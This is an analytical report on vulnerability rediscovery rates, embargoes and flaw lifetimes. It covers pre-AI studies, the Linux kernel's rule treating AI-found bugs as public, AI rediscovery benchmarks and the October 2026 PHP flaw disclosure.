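Repairs don't all take three months. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar race in which repair times vary at random. This replaces e^(−aR) with 1/(1+aR), where R is now the average repair time. The change makes almost no difference at the original speeds. At 200 times the speed, P is 89% for open code and 55% for closed code, instead of 99.6% and 67%, because some repairs are quick by luck. The benefit of secrecy also shrinks more slowly as speed increases, and is still about seven percentage points at 2,000 times the original speed.

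A more serious problem is that faster discovery can delay repairs. In the model of Cosandal and colleagues, flaws wait in a queue for the repair team. If the team is busy 80% of the time, a flaw takes on average five times as long to get through as the repair work itself, and at 90%, ten times as long. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds that AI can uncover years of old flaws at once, and that an overloaded team also gets worse at picking out the urgent ones. An owner who scans much faster without adding repair staff may increase R enough to lose most of the benefit.

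Attackers adjust how hard they search to the expected reward. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, they choose their effort after seeing the defences, and give up if the owner's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate is high enough. Hiding the source makes each hour of search less productive, so it also discourages effort. If an attacker would succeed 60% of the time against open code, making their search five times less productive would cut this to 23% at the same effort, and to 11% if they also searched less in response. The constant-rate race may therefore understate the value of secrecy against criminals who weigh effort against reward. Cheaper AI search has the opposite effect, because it makes less rewarding targets worth searching.

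In the race, both searchers also start at the same moment, but an owner can scan before release. At 200 times the old speed, a month of scanning and repairing before the program ships would catch about 96% of its flaws, and the race would matter only for the other 4%. Faster search therefore helps the owner of new code whether or not the source is public. The formula fits old code better, because that code is already in use and contains many flaws that nobody has looked for with the new tools.

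**The original example assumes one attacker.** If ten attackers search independently, their combined rate of success is ten times as high, and P rises to 87% for open code and 52% for closed code. So a is best understood as the combined rate of all attackers. Attackers who run the same AI model in the same way may add much less to a, because they will tend to find the same vulnerabilities.

Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who attract other attackers. In one of their examples, doubling the abilities of both sides raises the average number of attacks per flaw from 34 to infinity, because the number of attackers grows faster than owners can find the flaws. This result depends on strong assumptions that attackers keep attracting others at the same rate for as long as the flaw is open, and that the rate at which attackers arrive doubles while the rate at which they leave does not.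 Still, it shows that giving both sides the same tools can change the balance between them.

The formula assumes that the owner and the attacker find flaws independently of each other. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to find, and for these the repair time matters most. A flaw that is 20 times easier than average for both sides behaves like the 20× row of the table. There may also be flaws that the owner's tools can't detect. If these are a quarter of all flaws, an attacker will eventually find every one of them, and P rises to 51% for open code and 32% for closed code. That may take a long time, but the formula counts a flaw found after fifty years the same as one found next week, so it leaves out the benefit of delay.

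P is the risk from a single flaw, and an attacker may need only one. In a program with ten such flaws, the chance that the attacker gets at least one is 99% if the code is open and 63% if it is closed. With fifty flaws, it is about 99% even if the code is closed. Anderson gave the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker finds one of them in about a thousand hours, but a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of having found that bug. If any flaw will do, secrecy helps most when the code has fairly few flaws, and it is not obvious that NHS England's neglected prototypes did. Secrecy helps more when flaws differ in severity and only a few are useful to an attacker.

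The lower rate, a = 0.02, applies only while the attacker lacks the source. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) acknowledges that closed code may offer some defence, but notes that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard has gained access to companies' private code repositories. After such a theft, the attacker searches at the open rate, but the owner still gets no help from outside readers.

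## How often did independent researchers find the same flaw before AI?

The value of embargoes and of owners' scans of their own code depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Over nearly two decades before AI systems joined the search, researchers' estimates of this rate ranged from about 2% to about 22% of flaws. Much of the variation comes from differences in how they counted.

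### Duplicate credits

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that rediscovery was too rare to matter. He reasoned that if a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws and people find them more or less at random, two people will seldom find the same one. Reporting a flaw would then do little good, because attackers were unlikely to find it themselves, and the patch would reveal it to them.

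*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) measured how often people independently found the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit those who report flaws. From 2002 to 2004, the bulletins covered 288 flaws and named a reporter for 182 of them. For 14 of those 182 flaws (7.69%), two or three people had found the flaw independently. Ozment counted a case only if at least one of the finders confirmed the independent discovery in a published report or by email.

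He considered the figure conservative because Microsoft usually finished a patch within three months, and anyone who found the flaw after that had little reason to report it. Microsoft may also have left some duplicates uncredited. But the percentage excludes the 106 flaws with no named reporter. If they are included, the rate is 14 out of 288, or 4.9%. Either rate is too high for Rescorla's argument, which depends on rediscovery being negligible.

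*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. According to CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery*, the study found that 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25%, were found independently by more than one researcher, with similar rates for Firefox. Later papers cite a mean of 4.6% for Chrome from the same study, perhaps because that figure is not an average over the whole set of flaws.

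### A private stock of flaws

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, studied people who find flaws and keep them secret. A company they call BUSBY let them examine 207 of its exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to attack a system. BUSBY, whose customers included governments, had collected them between 2002 and 2016. For each exploit, an analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes searching for any sign that an outsider had published the flaw. Even a mailing-list post that described it as an ordinary bug counted.

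Over the whole 14 years, others found and published about 40% of the flaws. But a company that keeps flaws would discard the ones that had become public from time to time, so Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of the remaining flaws that became public each year, removing those flaws before calculating the next year's share. The median yearly share was 5.76%. For 90-day periods, the median was 0.87%.

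Risk Based Security, a vulnerability-tracking firm, found a result ranging from under 1% to 40% hard to believe. The range is plausible, since a flaw is far more likely to become public in 14 years than in 90 days. The medians are harder to reconcile, because four 90-day periods at 0.87% compound to only 3.4%, compared with the one-year median of 5.76%. Discoveries that come in bunches may explain the gap, since many short periods would then contain none. With 30-day periods, the median was zero.

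The yearly figure may be too low for the same reason. RAND also estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. At the constant rate of discovery RAND assumed, that works out to about 13.5% a year. The 6.9-year estimate uses only the 127 exploits with complete dates, so the two figures come from different samples. Still, 5.7% is probably low even for BUSBY's own flaws.

### Böck's objections

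RAND's press release, which Phys.org republished as *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), described the 5.7% as the yearly likelihood of two people finding the same flaw. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* asked whether the evidence failed to support the idea that governments endanger everyone by keeping flaws secret. Dave Aitel, the security company founder who had argued with Swire, agreed completely that it did.

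Hanno Böck, who finds software bugs himself, thought the data were so weak that RAND's conclusions were almost meaningless. RAND does not identify the company it calls BUSBY, and BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive, so nobody else can check the data. A firm that deals in secret flaws benefits from evidence that secret flaws stay secret, and Böck called it inexcusable that the report doesn't discuss this conflict of interest.

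His main objection was that RAND had not measured how often two rival attackers hold the same flaw, which is the question people care about. RAND had no data on BUSBY's rivals, so it measured how often the public found BUSBY's flaws and assumed that rivals would find them at a similar rate. Ablon and Bogart admit in the body of the report that this is "a weak assumption", but Böck pointed out that people who read only the summary or the press release would not learn this.

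Böck is right about the rivals, as Ablon and Bogart largely acknowledge in their RAND report. They wrote that two private groups might overlap more than 5.7%, because both look for similar flaws with similar methods, or less, because neither needs many flaws in the same product. They had asked several organisations for data, but only one agreed.

The best reply to Böck is that 5.7% still works as a rough minimum for flaws like BUSBY's. Anyone who independently publishes a flaw has found it, so the share of flaws that somebody else found must be at least as high as the share published this way. Rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet would only raise it. The minimum is rough because a few flaws may have become public when a victim caught one of BUSBY's customers using them, which isn't independent discovery. Aitel and the press release treated 5.7% as an estimate, but it is much less reassuring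 to people who hold flaws in secret if it is a minimum.

### Public bug trackers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), which began circulating in the same week as RAND's report, gave much higher figures. It used the public or semi-public records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The March version covered more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. The figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days for Android, and 12.57% within 60 days for Chrome. The rate for the whole dataset generally rose over eight years, to 19.6% in 2016.

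Herr and colleagues combined these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was keeping secret. They suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

The October version is smaller and more cautious. Prompted by reviewers' comments, the team rechecked its data and found that it had relied too heavily on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker. Some duplicates were repeat reports of the same flaw by one person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic system for testing the browser with junk input. The team checked the labelled duplicates by hand and kept only those reported by two different parties. It also restricted the Chrome data to stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run.

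That left 2,679 flaws, of which 340, or 12.7%, were also found by someone else. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798), 14.0% for Firefox (66 of 472), 21.9% for Android (77 of 352) and 3.5% for OpenSSL (2 of 57). Firefox's rate was 17.1% before the correction. Herr and colleagues also withdrew the NSA calculation, because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws agencies keep. They still thought RAND's figure was too low.

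In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues repeated the exercise for the two browsers with far more data, covering 21,453 distinct flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 4,804 in Firefox. For stable releases, the rediscovery rates were 8.63% in Chromium and 9.27% in Firefox. For development releases, which mostly testers use, they were 4.26% and 12.37%.

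People rediscovered more flaws in Chromium's stable releases than in its development releases, but in Firefox they rediscovered more in development releases. Repair times probably explain much of this difference. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to fix flaws in stable releases and 12 days in development releases. Firefox's developers took 74 days for stable releases and 103 days for development releases.

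### Why the figures differ

| Study | Flaws | Second finder | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another credited reporter | 7.69% before the patch |
| Finifter and colleagues | 668 in Chrome | Another party | 2.25% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 exploits held by one company | Anyone who published the flaw | 5.76% in the median year |
| Herr and colleagues, October | 2,679 in four open-source products | Another reporter, or the developer's own team | 12.7% before the patch |
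| Atefi and colleagues | 26,257 in two browsers | Another reporter, or the developer's own team | 8.63% and 9.27% in stable releases |

The datasets contain different kinds of flaws. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into reliable attacks, which its researchers may have found by slow manual analysis, while bug trackers also contain flaws that anyone's automatic tools would find. Severity also seems to affect how often flaws are rediscovered, though not consistently. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that outsiders rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of the next tier. But Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rates in both browsers, possibly because they earn the largest rewards.

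Studies of bug trackers count rediscoveries only until the developers release a patch, since nobody earns anything by reporting a flaw that is already fixed. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr's team that a patch could take as little as seven days, which may be why OpenSSL's rediscovery rate is low.

Most finders are also people who report the flaws they find, and attackers may look in different places. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. These were more often severe, and more often in stable releases, than the flaws that outside bug hunters reported. There are too few of them to tell how well bug hunters represent attackers.

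All of these studies count a duplicate only if somebody reports it and somebody else records it. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so one of the best-known rediscoveries is missing from Herr's OpenSSL data. The studies also miss rediscoveries by criminals and spies, who don't report the flaws they find.

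Some errors inflate the count of independent discoveries. CERT/CC has seen bounty hunters share a finding before submitting it so that several of them could claim a reward. Even a researcher's casual remark about finding something interesting in a product can lead others to look there, and their reports are then counted as independent.

### Converting to a yearly rate

To compare a 60-day figure with a one-year figure, we can assume that others find a flaw at a constant rate of r per year, as the race model does for the attacker's search. The chance that somebody has found it within t years is then p = 1 − e^(−rt), so r = −ln(1 − p)/t.

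RAND's figure of 5.7% rediscovered in one year gives r = −ln(0.943), or about 0.059 a year. The March figure for Chrome, 12.57% in 60 days, gives 0.134 for the 60 days, or about 0.82 a year, which is 14 times as high. At that rate, others would find 56% of Chrome's flaws within a year.

Nobody has observed anything like that. The October data for Chrome show what goes wrong, because they follow the same flaws over several periods.

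| Time since first report | Share rediscovered | Implied yearly rate | Implied share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9% | 0.86 | 58% |
| 3 months | 9.5% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 0.11 | 10% |

Someone who had only the first month's data would predict nearly six times as many rediscoveries as the tracker recorded.

Part of the shortfall arises because developers fix flaws, leaving fewer for anyone to rediscover. The count therefore flattens even if the remaining flaws are as easy to find as ever. This makes 10.2% too low a rediscovery rate for a flaw that stays secret and unrepaired for a whole year. Atefi and colleagues therefore calculated each day's rate only among flaws that were still open. The rate still fell steeply. The curve they fitted for Chromium, 0.01 × t^(−0.70), gives a rediscovery chance of about 1% on the first day, 0.09% on day 30 and 0.04% on day 100.

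The most likely explanation is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose 10.2% of Chrome's flaws are easy, so that somebody else finds each of them after about 27 days on average, and nobody else ever finds the rest. The share rediscovered would then be 6.9% after one month, 9.9% after three and 10.2% after a year, very close to the real figures. A constant rate of rediscovery works well for the easy flaws but gives absurd results when applied to all flaws.

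Discoveries also bunch together because whatever led the first person to a flaw often leads others to it. Ozment listed several such causes, including shared tools, newly released products and newly discovered types of flaw. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. The rate of rediscovery probably falls as this kind of interest fades.

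Based on the October figures for Chrome, cutting an embargo from about three months to one, as Anthropic now plans for serious flaws, would have lowered the chance of a collision from 9.5% to 6.9%. Most of the collisions happened within the first 30 days, so the shorter embargo would not have prevented them.

### An upper extreme

In hacking contests, several teams attack the same programs at the same time. Cyentia's *Probability of Zero-Day Co-Discovery at Scale* cites data from eight such events between 2013 and 2016, in which 171 of the 228 flaws (75%) were found by more than one team. Cyentia did not think this rate was realistic for ordinary software, and it almost certainly isn't, because contest organisers choose small targets with flaws that people can find in the time allowed, whereas Chrome has millions of lines of code and its bug hunters look wherever they like. But the contests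 show that rediscovery can be the normal outcome when many skilled people examine the same small piece of code at once.

### What a low or high rate would mean

If the rediscovery rate is low, a secret flaw tends to stay secret, so embargoes and a spy agency's private collection of flaws are fairly safe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, the American government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose would rarely choose disclosure. A low rate also hurts defenders because a rival probably holds different flaws, so fixing one seldom takes a flaw away from the rival.

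If the rate of rediscovery is high, keeping a flaw quiet gives little protection because somebody else will soon find it, but each fix is likely to remove a flaw that an attacker also knows about. Discourse's plan to scan and patch before attackers do depends on a high rate. If, as Pumfleet complains, every scanner reports something different, the rate is low.

Ablon and Bogart noted that a low rediscovery rate can have two causes. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. If they are plentiful, an attacker who loses one can soon find another, so repairs achieve little. If they are scarce and hard to find, each repair matters a good deal even though rediscovery is rare. An owner can't tell which is the case from the rediscovery rate alone.

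Even at a low rate, somebody else is likely to find at least one flaw in a large set. Cyentia imagined ten security firms that each keep five zero-days to use in test attacks on their clients. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds at least one of the 50 within a year is about 95%. At RAND's 90-day rate of 0.87%, somebody else is more likely than not to find at least one flaw in a set of 80. In November 2026, Anthropic's list contained about 4,450 reported flaws that, as far as the company knew, had not been fixed. If they all stayed open for another 90 days, other people would find about 39 of them at RAND's rate and about 420 at Chrome's three-month rate.

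## How often do AI systems find the same flaw?

Willy Tarreau, who helps run the Linux kernel's private security mailing list, wrote that every day the list was now receiving reports of the same bug from two people using slightly different tools, which had never happened before. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted his statement in April. The list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by spring 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. An earlier rise, to about ten a week, had consisted of worthless AI output, but most of the new reports were correct.

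Tarreau gave no rate, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. If one report a day is a duplicate, a day with five reports has four distinct flaws and a day with ten has nine. One flaw each day has two finders, so roughly 11% to 25% of flaws have a second finder. Herr and colleagues found 12.7% in four open-source products, but they counted every rediscovery up to the patch, which could take months. The kernel's duplicates arrive much closer together. In a May post to *Documentation*, a discussion on the kernel's public mailing list, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of the same issue within two days.

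The rough rate could be too low, since there may have been several duplicates a day. It could also be too high, because some people report bugs that are already fixed, and Herr and colleagues would not have counted those as rediscoveries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, maintainers spent part of their time pointing people to fixes that were weeks old. Neither Tarreau's messages nor the kernel's documentation gives a share of duplicates based on a count.

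### The kernel's rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in the same discussion that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He argued that a private list makes bugs harder to deal with, and that the only reason to use one is that the bug is secret. But he reasoned that if somebody finds a bug with more or less standard AI tools, without special hardware or the resources of a state, others can find it the same way, and it "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET". He later added that private handling makes the problem of duplicate reports worse, because reporters can't see what others have already sent in. He admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced his view.

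Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed "violently" after two months of duplicates. He also claimed that a finding becomes public because AI companies train later models on their models' output. This argument is weak because, even if a company does so, an attacker would still have to get the later model to produce the flaw.

Tarreau thought Torvalds was "only 99.9%" right. From his own use of the tools, he believed that a lot depends on how a person works with the model, and even more on luck, so someone who had steered a model for a long time might find a flaw that nobody else had found. He wanted an exception for such people but expected most reporters to think they qualified.

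The final rule, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, has no such exception. Anyone who used AI to identify a bug must treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The reporter writes to the responsible maintainers and to public lists, as Tarreau had set out, but leaves out the reproducer (the input or program that triggers the bug) and sends it privately if a maintainer asks. The kernel had less secrecy to lose than most projects, because even when a bug is private, its developers hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases.

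Joshua Peisach (2026) objected in the same discussion that a bug anyone can find is different from one that everyone has found. He pointed out that anyone can already look for bugs in public source code, yet nobody treats all of those bugs as disclosed. A public report draws the attention of people who would not otherwise have looked. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase has a finite number of bugs.

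Peisach is right that a duplicate report exposes a flaw much less than publication does. Two honest reports in two days make it more likely that some attacker also knows about the flaw, but a post on a public list reveals it to every attacker who reads the list. Torvalds's rule makes sense if the public process produces a fix quickly enough to make up for that extra exposure. His argument about the maintainers' workload is stronger, and it would hold even if no attacker ever found the same bugs.

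Other maintainers were leaning the same way. On oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, one wrote that he was tempted to assume that anything found with a language model was easy for others to find, and to give up on embargoes. In the same discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) replied that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports are too few to settle the matter. If 11% of flaws had a second finder, twelve reports would contain no duplicates about a quarter of the time. At 25%, that would happen about 3% of the time.

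### Two experiments

People who report kernel flaws differ in their tools, their skill and where they choose to look. Researchers have tested how much the models' findings overlap by giving several models the same code, which contained a flaw that another AI system had already found.

The security company AISLE has an AI analyser credited with finding more than 280 published flaws in 78 projects. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 of these flaws from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl, and tested whether cheaper models could find them again. They chose ten models, five with open weights and five small ones from OpenAI and Google, and left out the strongest models. In each test, a model received one to seven source files that included the flaw. It could also search the rest of the project, but it could not see the fix or any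 description of the flaw.

Each model made four passes over every flaw and could report up to five findings per pass. The scanner then discarded weak findings, and a larger model judged the rest without information about which model had produced them. It gave credit only if a finding had the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the published flaw.

The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four passes, and the weakest found 38. The ten models together found 84. In these runs, each model first wrote itself a briefing on the code, which made little difference on average. The programming language mattered more. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C, the language most operating systems are written in.

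David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, used a harder set of six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic had linked these flaws to Mythos Preview, or David and Gervais could connect them to it with high confidence. They gave three models the vulnerable file for each flaw and tools for reading the code, but no way to run the program. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and David and Gervais marked the results by hand. Six of the 54 attempts found the target flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of those six, finding the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2 found none of the flaws.

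The model identifier in David and Gervais's paper, claude-opus-4-20250514, is dated May 2025, so their Claude result may come from a model about a year older than the one they named.

| | HoF-Bench | Mythos-linked study |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 95, in C, PHP and JavaScript | 6, all in C |
| Models | Ten, none of them frontier models | Three |
| Attempts at each flaw | Four | Three |
| Findings allowed per attempt | Up to five | One per file |
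| Best model found | 65 of 95 | 2 of 6 |

Much of the gap between 68% and six out of 54 comes from differences in counting. Simecek and colleagues counted a flaw as found if any of four passes found it. By that standard, GPT-5.5 found two of David and Gervais's six flaws, or 33%, close to the median model's 31% on C code in HoF-Bench. David and Gervais also allowed only one finding per file, and their models usually reported something else that looked suspicious. GPT-5.5 once reported one of the six flaws when it was supposed to be looking for another in the same file.

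Their set shows what makes a flaw hard to find twice. In the FreeBSD flaw, which accounted for four of the six hits, the dangerous copy and the length the attacker controls are in the same place. One of the FFmpeg flaws that nobody found is much harder to see, because each line involved looks reasonable on its own. FFmpeg marks empty entries in a table with the number 65,535 and also numbers the slices of a video frame. If a frame has enough slices, one gets the number 65,535 and the program treats it as an empty entry.

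### Repeated runs and borrowed files

Language models don't give the same answer every time. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a flaw on one pass, it has a 76% chance of finding it at least once in four (1 − 0.7⁴). In HoF-Bench, each model found between 12 and 20 more flaws in four passes than in one, and a single pass found on average 68% of the flaws the same model found in four.

Running a model again doesn't help with a flaw it can't find, but a different model may find it. Suppose model A finds one flaw half the time and never finds a second flaw, while model B does the reverse. Four passes with A will find 0.94 flaws on average, but two passes with each will find 1.5. Simecek and colleagues got a smaller gain in practice. One pass from each of the four best models found about 68 flaws, against 65 for four passes of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna. Twelve passes split among three cheap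 models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of the four GPT-5.6 luna passes.

This partly supports both sides of the argument between Cal.com and Discourse. Pumfleet was right that one scanner's list is incomplete, since the other nine models found 19 flaws that GPT-5.6 luna missed in four passes with a briefing. But running several models several times costs very little, and an owner who does so will find most of what another user of those models would find.

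Both experiments leave out the search for the right file. Large projects have thousands of files, and most contain no flaw worth reporting. If two people each scan a random tenth of the files, using a model that finds 68% of the flaws in the files it scans, the second person will find only about 7% of the first person's flaws. If both scan everything, or both ask a model to rank the files and start at the top, as Anthropic's team did, they will look in the same places and the rate will be much closer to 68%. Scanning everything also produces more findings to check. In HoF-Bench, a model with a briefing reported about four separate findings for every flaw it rediscovered, even in files known to contain one.

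Other features of HoF-Bench push the rate up. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, and they modelled their scanner on a simple one the company had released earlier. AI systems had already found all 95 flaws, so the rates measure how often AI rediscovers such flaws under favourable conditions. On the other hand, the ten models were all cheap, and a stronger one would probably have found more.

### PHP2Shell

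In October 2026, several teams turned out to know about the same two undisclosed flaws in PHP itself, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. One occurred when a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, as The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains.

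This flaw first came up in an outside audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to run code, and every fix they considered risked breaking something, such as third-party extensions. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws with a working attack.

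Accounts differ on how many others found the flaws independently. Greig reports that OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them while auditing PHP. But *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes OpenAI and Wiz as having verified Calif's discovery. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer working with the PHP Foundation, says OpenAI and Wiz reported further ways to attack with the same root cause. Calif had also been auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, so Calif and OpenAI were not searching separately. Depending on which account is right, there were between zero and three independent rediscoveries.

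Fixing PHP meant telling a lot more people. The project ships source code, and most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which needed the patch in advance. The team also briefed firewall companies, while OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts. The plan was to publish on 22 October.

Rumours began to spread on social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. PHP brought the release forward to 21 October. Chainguard, one of the distributors, published patched versions more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Its chief executive said that reports of working exploits justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports were unreliable,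 and Dusch said that several of the supposed exploits he checked worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

Somebody apparently knew about the flaw before the rumours started. Amazon recorded an attempted attack two days before the rumours and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from one of the many people who already knew. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after the release. Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted".

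The embargo held for 67 days, from Calif's report to the first recorded attempt, although several organisations knew about the flaws for at least part of that time. As far as the public record shows, a mistaken video and a distributor's early release ended it. Rediscovery by friendly parties may do more harm through leaks than through the second discovery itself, because each extra finder is another organisation that has to keep the flaw secret.

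The case also makes it harder to say what counts as the same flaw. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). If two teams find different routes to one root cause and the fix closes only one route, a strict judge like the one in HoF-Bench might count two flaws. The defender cares whether fixing what the first team found also fixes what the second team found.

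### What a proper rate would need

Two findings count as a rediscovery only if they are of the same flaw. Suppose two AI companies each announced that they had found a weakness in widely used cryptography, without naming the algorithm. If it was the same weakness, that would be strong evidence that AI systems find the same deep flaws as well as the same easy ones. If the weaknesses were different, the announcements would show only that the two companies had reached similar abilities at about the same time.

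The number of people searching matters as much as how good the models are. Suppose one person has found a flaw, and each of n others scanning the same code has an independent chance p of finding it too. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one searcher finds it | 9 others searching | 99 others searching |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 63% |
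| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The kernel has a very large number of searchers, and many of them probably give standard tools similar instructions. Flaws in the top row will reach the security list several times within days, so an embargo on them protects very little, while only one finder may know about those in the bottom row for years. The same documentation that calls duplicates systematic also describes AI as an efficient way to find bugs in "rarely explored areas", where n is small. In HoF-Bench, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed 11 that AISLE's analyser had found, nine of them in C.

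The duplicate reports on the kernel's mailing list are good evidence that AI systems find the same easy flaws in popular code, but poor evidence about harder flaws or less popular code. People who report flaws for credit have good reason to look for ones they can find quickly. An attacker may do the same, or may spend a month on a single target with a stronger model, and the duplicate reports don't show what that attacker would find.

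To measure the rediscovery rate properly, researchers would start with a complete list of the flaws that one party found with AI, including those nobody else reported. They would track each flaw from the first report to the fix and record when another party found it independently. They would remove flaws from the denominator as developers fixed them, as Atefi and colleagues did, and report how many searchers there were and which models they used. Anthropic's list of reported flaws would be a good one to use if maintainers disclosed which of those flaws other people had also reported. Like RAND's figure, the resulting rate would be a minimum.

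## How long do flaws survive, and how long is an old copy worth searching?

An old copy of source code helps an attacker only while its flaws are still in the software that people run. Critics said it was pointless for NHS England to tell its staff to hide their code because other people already had copies, but the usefulness of those copies depends on how long the flaws last. Published estimates of how long flaws last range from under three years to nearly seven, partly because researchers measure from different start and end points.

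### When the clock starts and stops

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that finished repairing it. They collected 5,914 published flaws in eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium. For 1,171 flaws, they had a record of which change introduced the flaw. For the rest, they estimated that date by averaging the dates when developers had last edited the lines around each repair. The estimate for a single flaw is often wrong by a year or more, but the errors mostly cancel in a large sample. For the flaws with known dates, the estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average.

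The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median was about three years. Projects ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium to 4.7 in the Linux kernel, 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in tcpdump, a network-monitoring tool. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so developers fixed about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, whether those flaws were one year old or ten. The sample contains only flaws that somebody found and fixed, so 4.1 years is probably too short for flaws in general.

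*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for taking security seriously. It traced the 140 flaws reported in the seven and a half years after the version released in May 1998. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in that version, and half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported. The 2.6 years is a minimum, because some flaws were older than that version and others were still undiscovered when the study ended.

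Defense Daily explained that the 6.9 years Ablon and Bogart calculated for BUSBY's secret flaws runs from first private discovery to public disclosure, so it leaves out the time a flaw sat in the code before BUSBY found it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of such flaws become public within 1.5 years and that another quarter stay secret for more than 9.5. At those rates, an attacker who found a flaw in an old copy and kept quiet could expect it to stay secret for years. Using the flaw shortens that time. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that zero-day attacks go on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

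Of the flaws in BUSBY's records, 74 were in open source programs, 123 were in closed source programs, and ten were in programs that were mixed or unclassified. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that was a statistically significant predictor of a long or short life, and thought they probably had too little data. Their study therefore doesn't show whether secret flaws last longer in closed programs.

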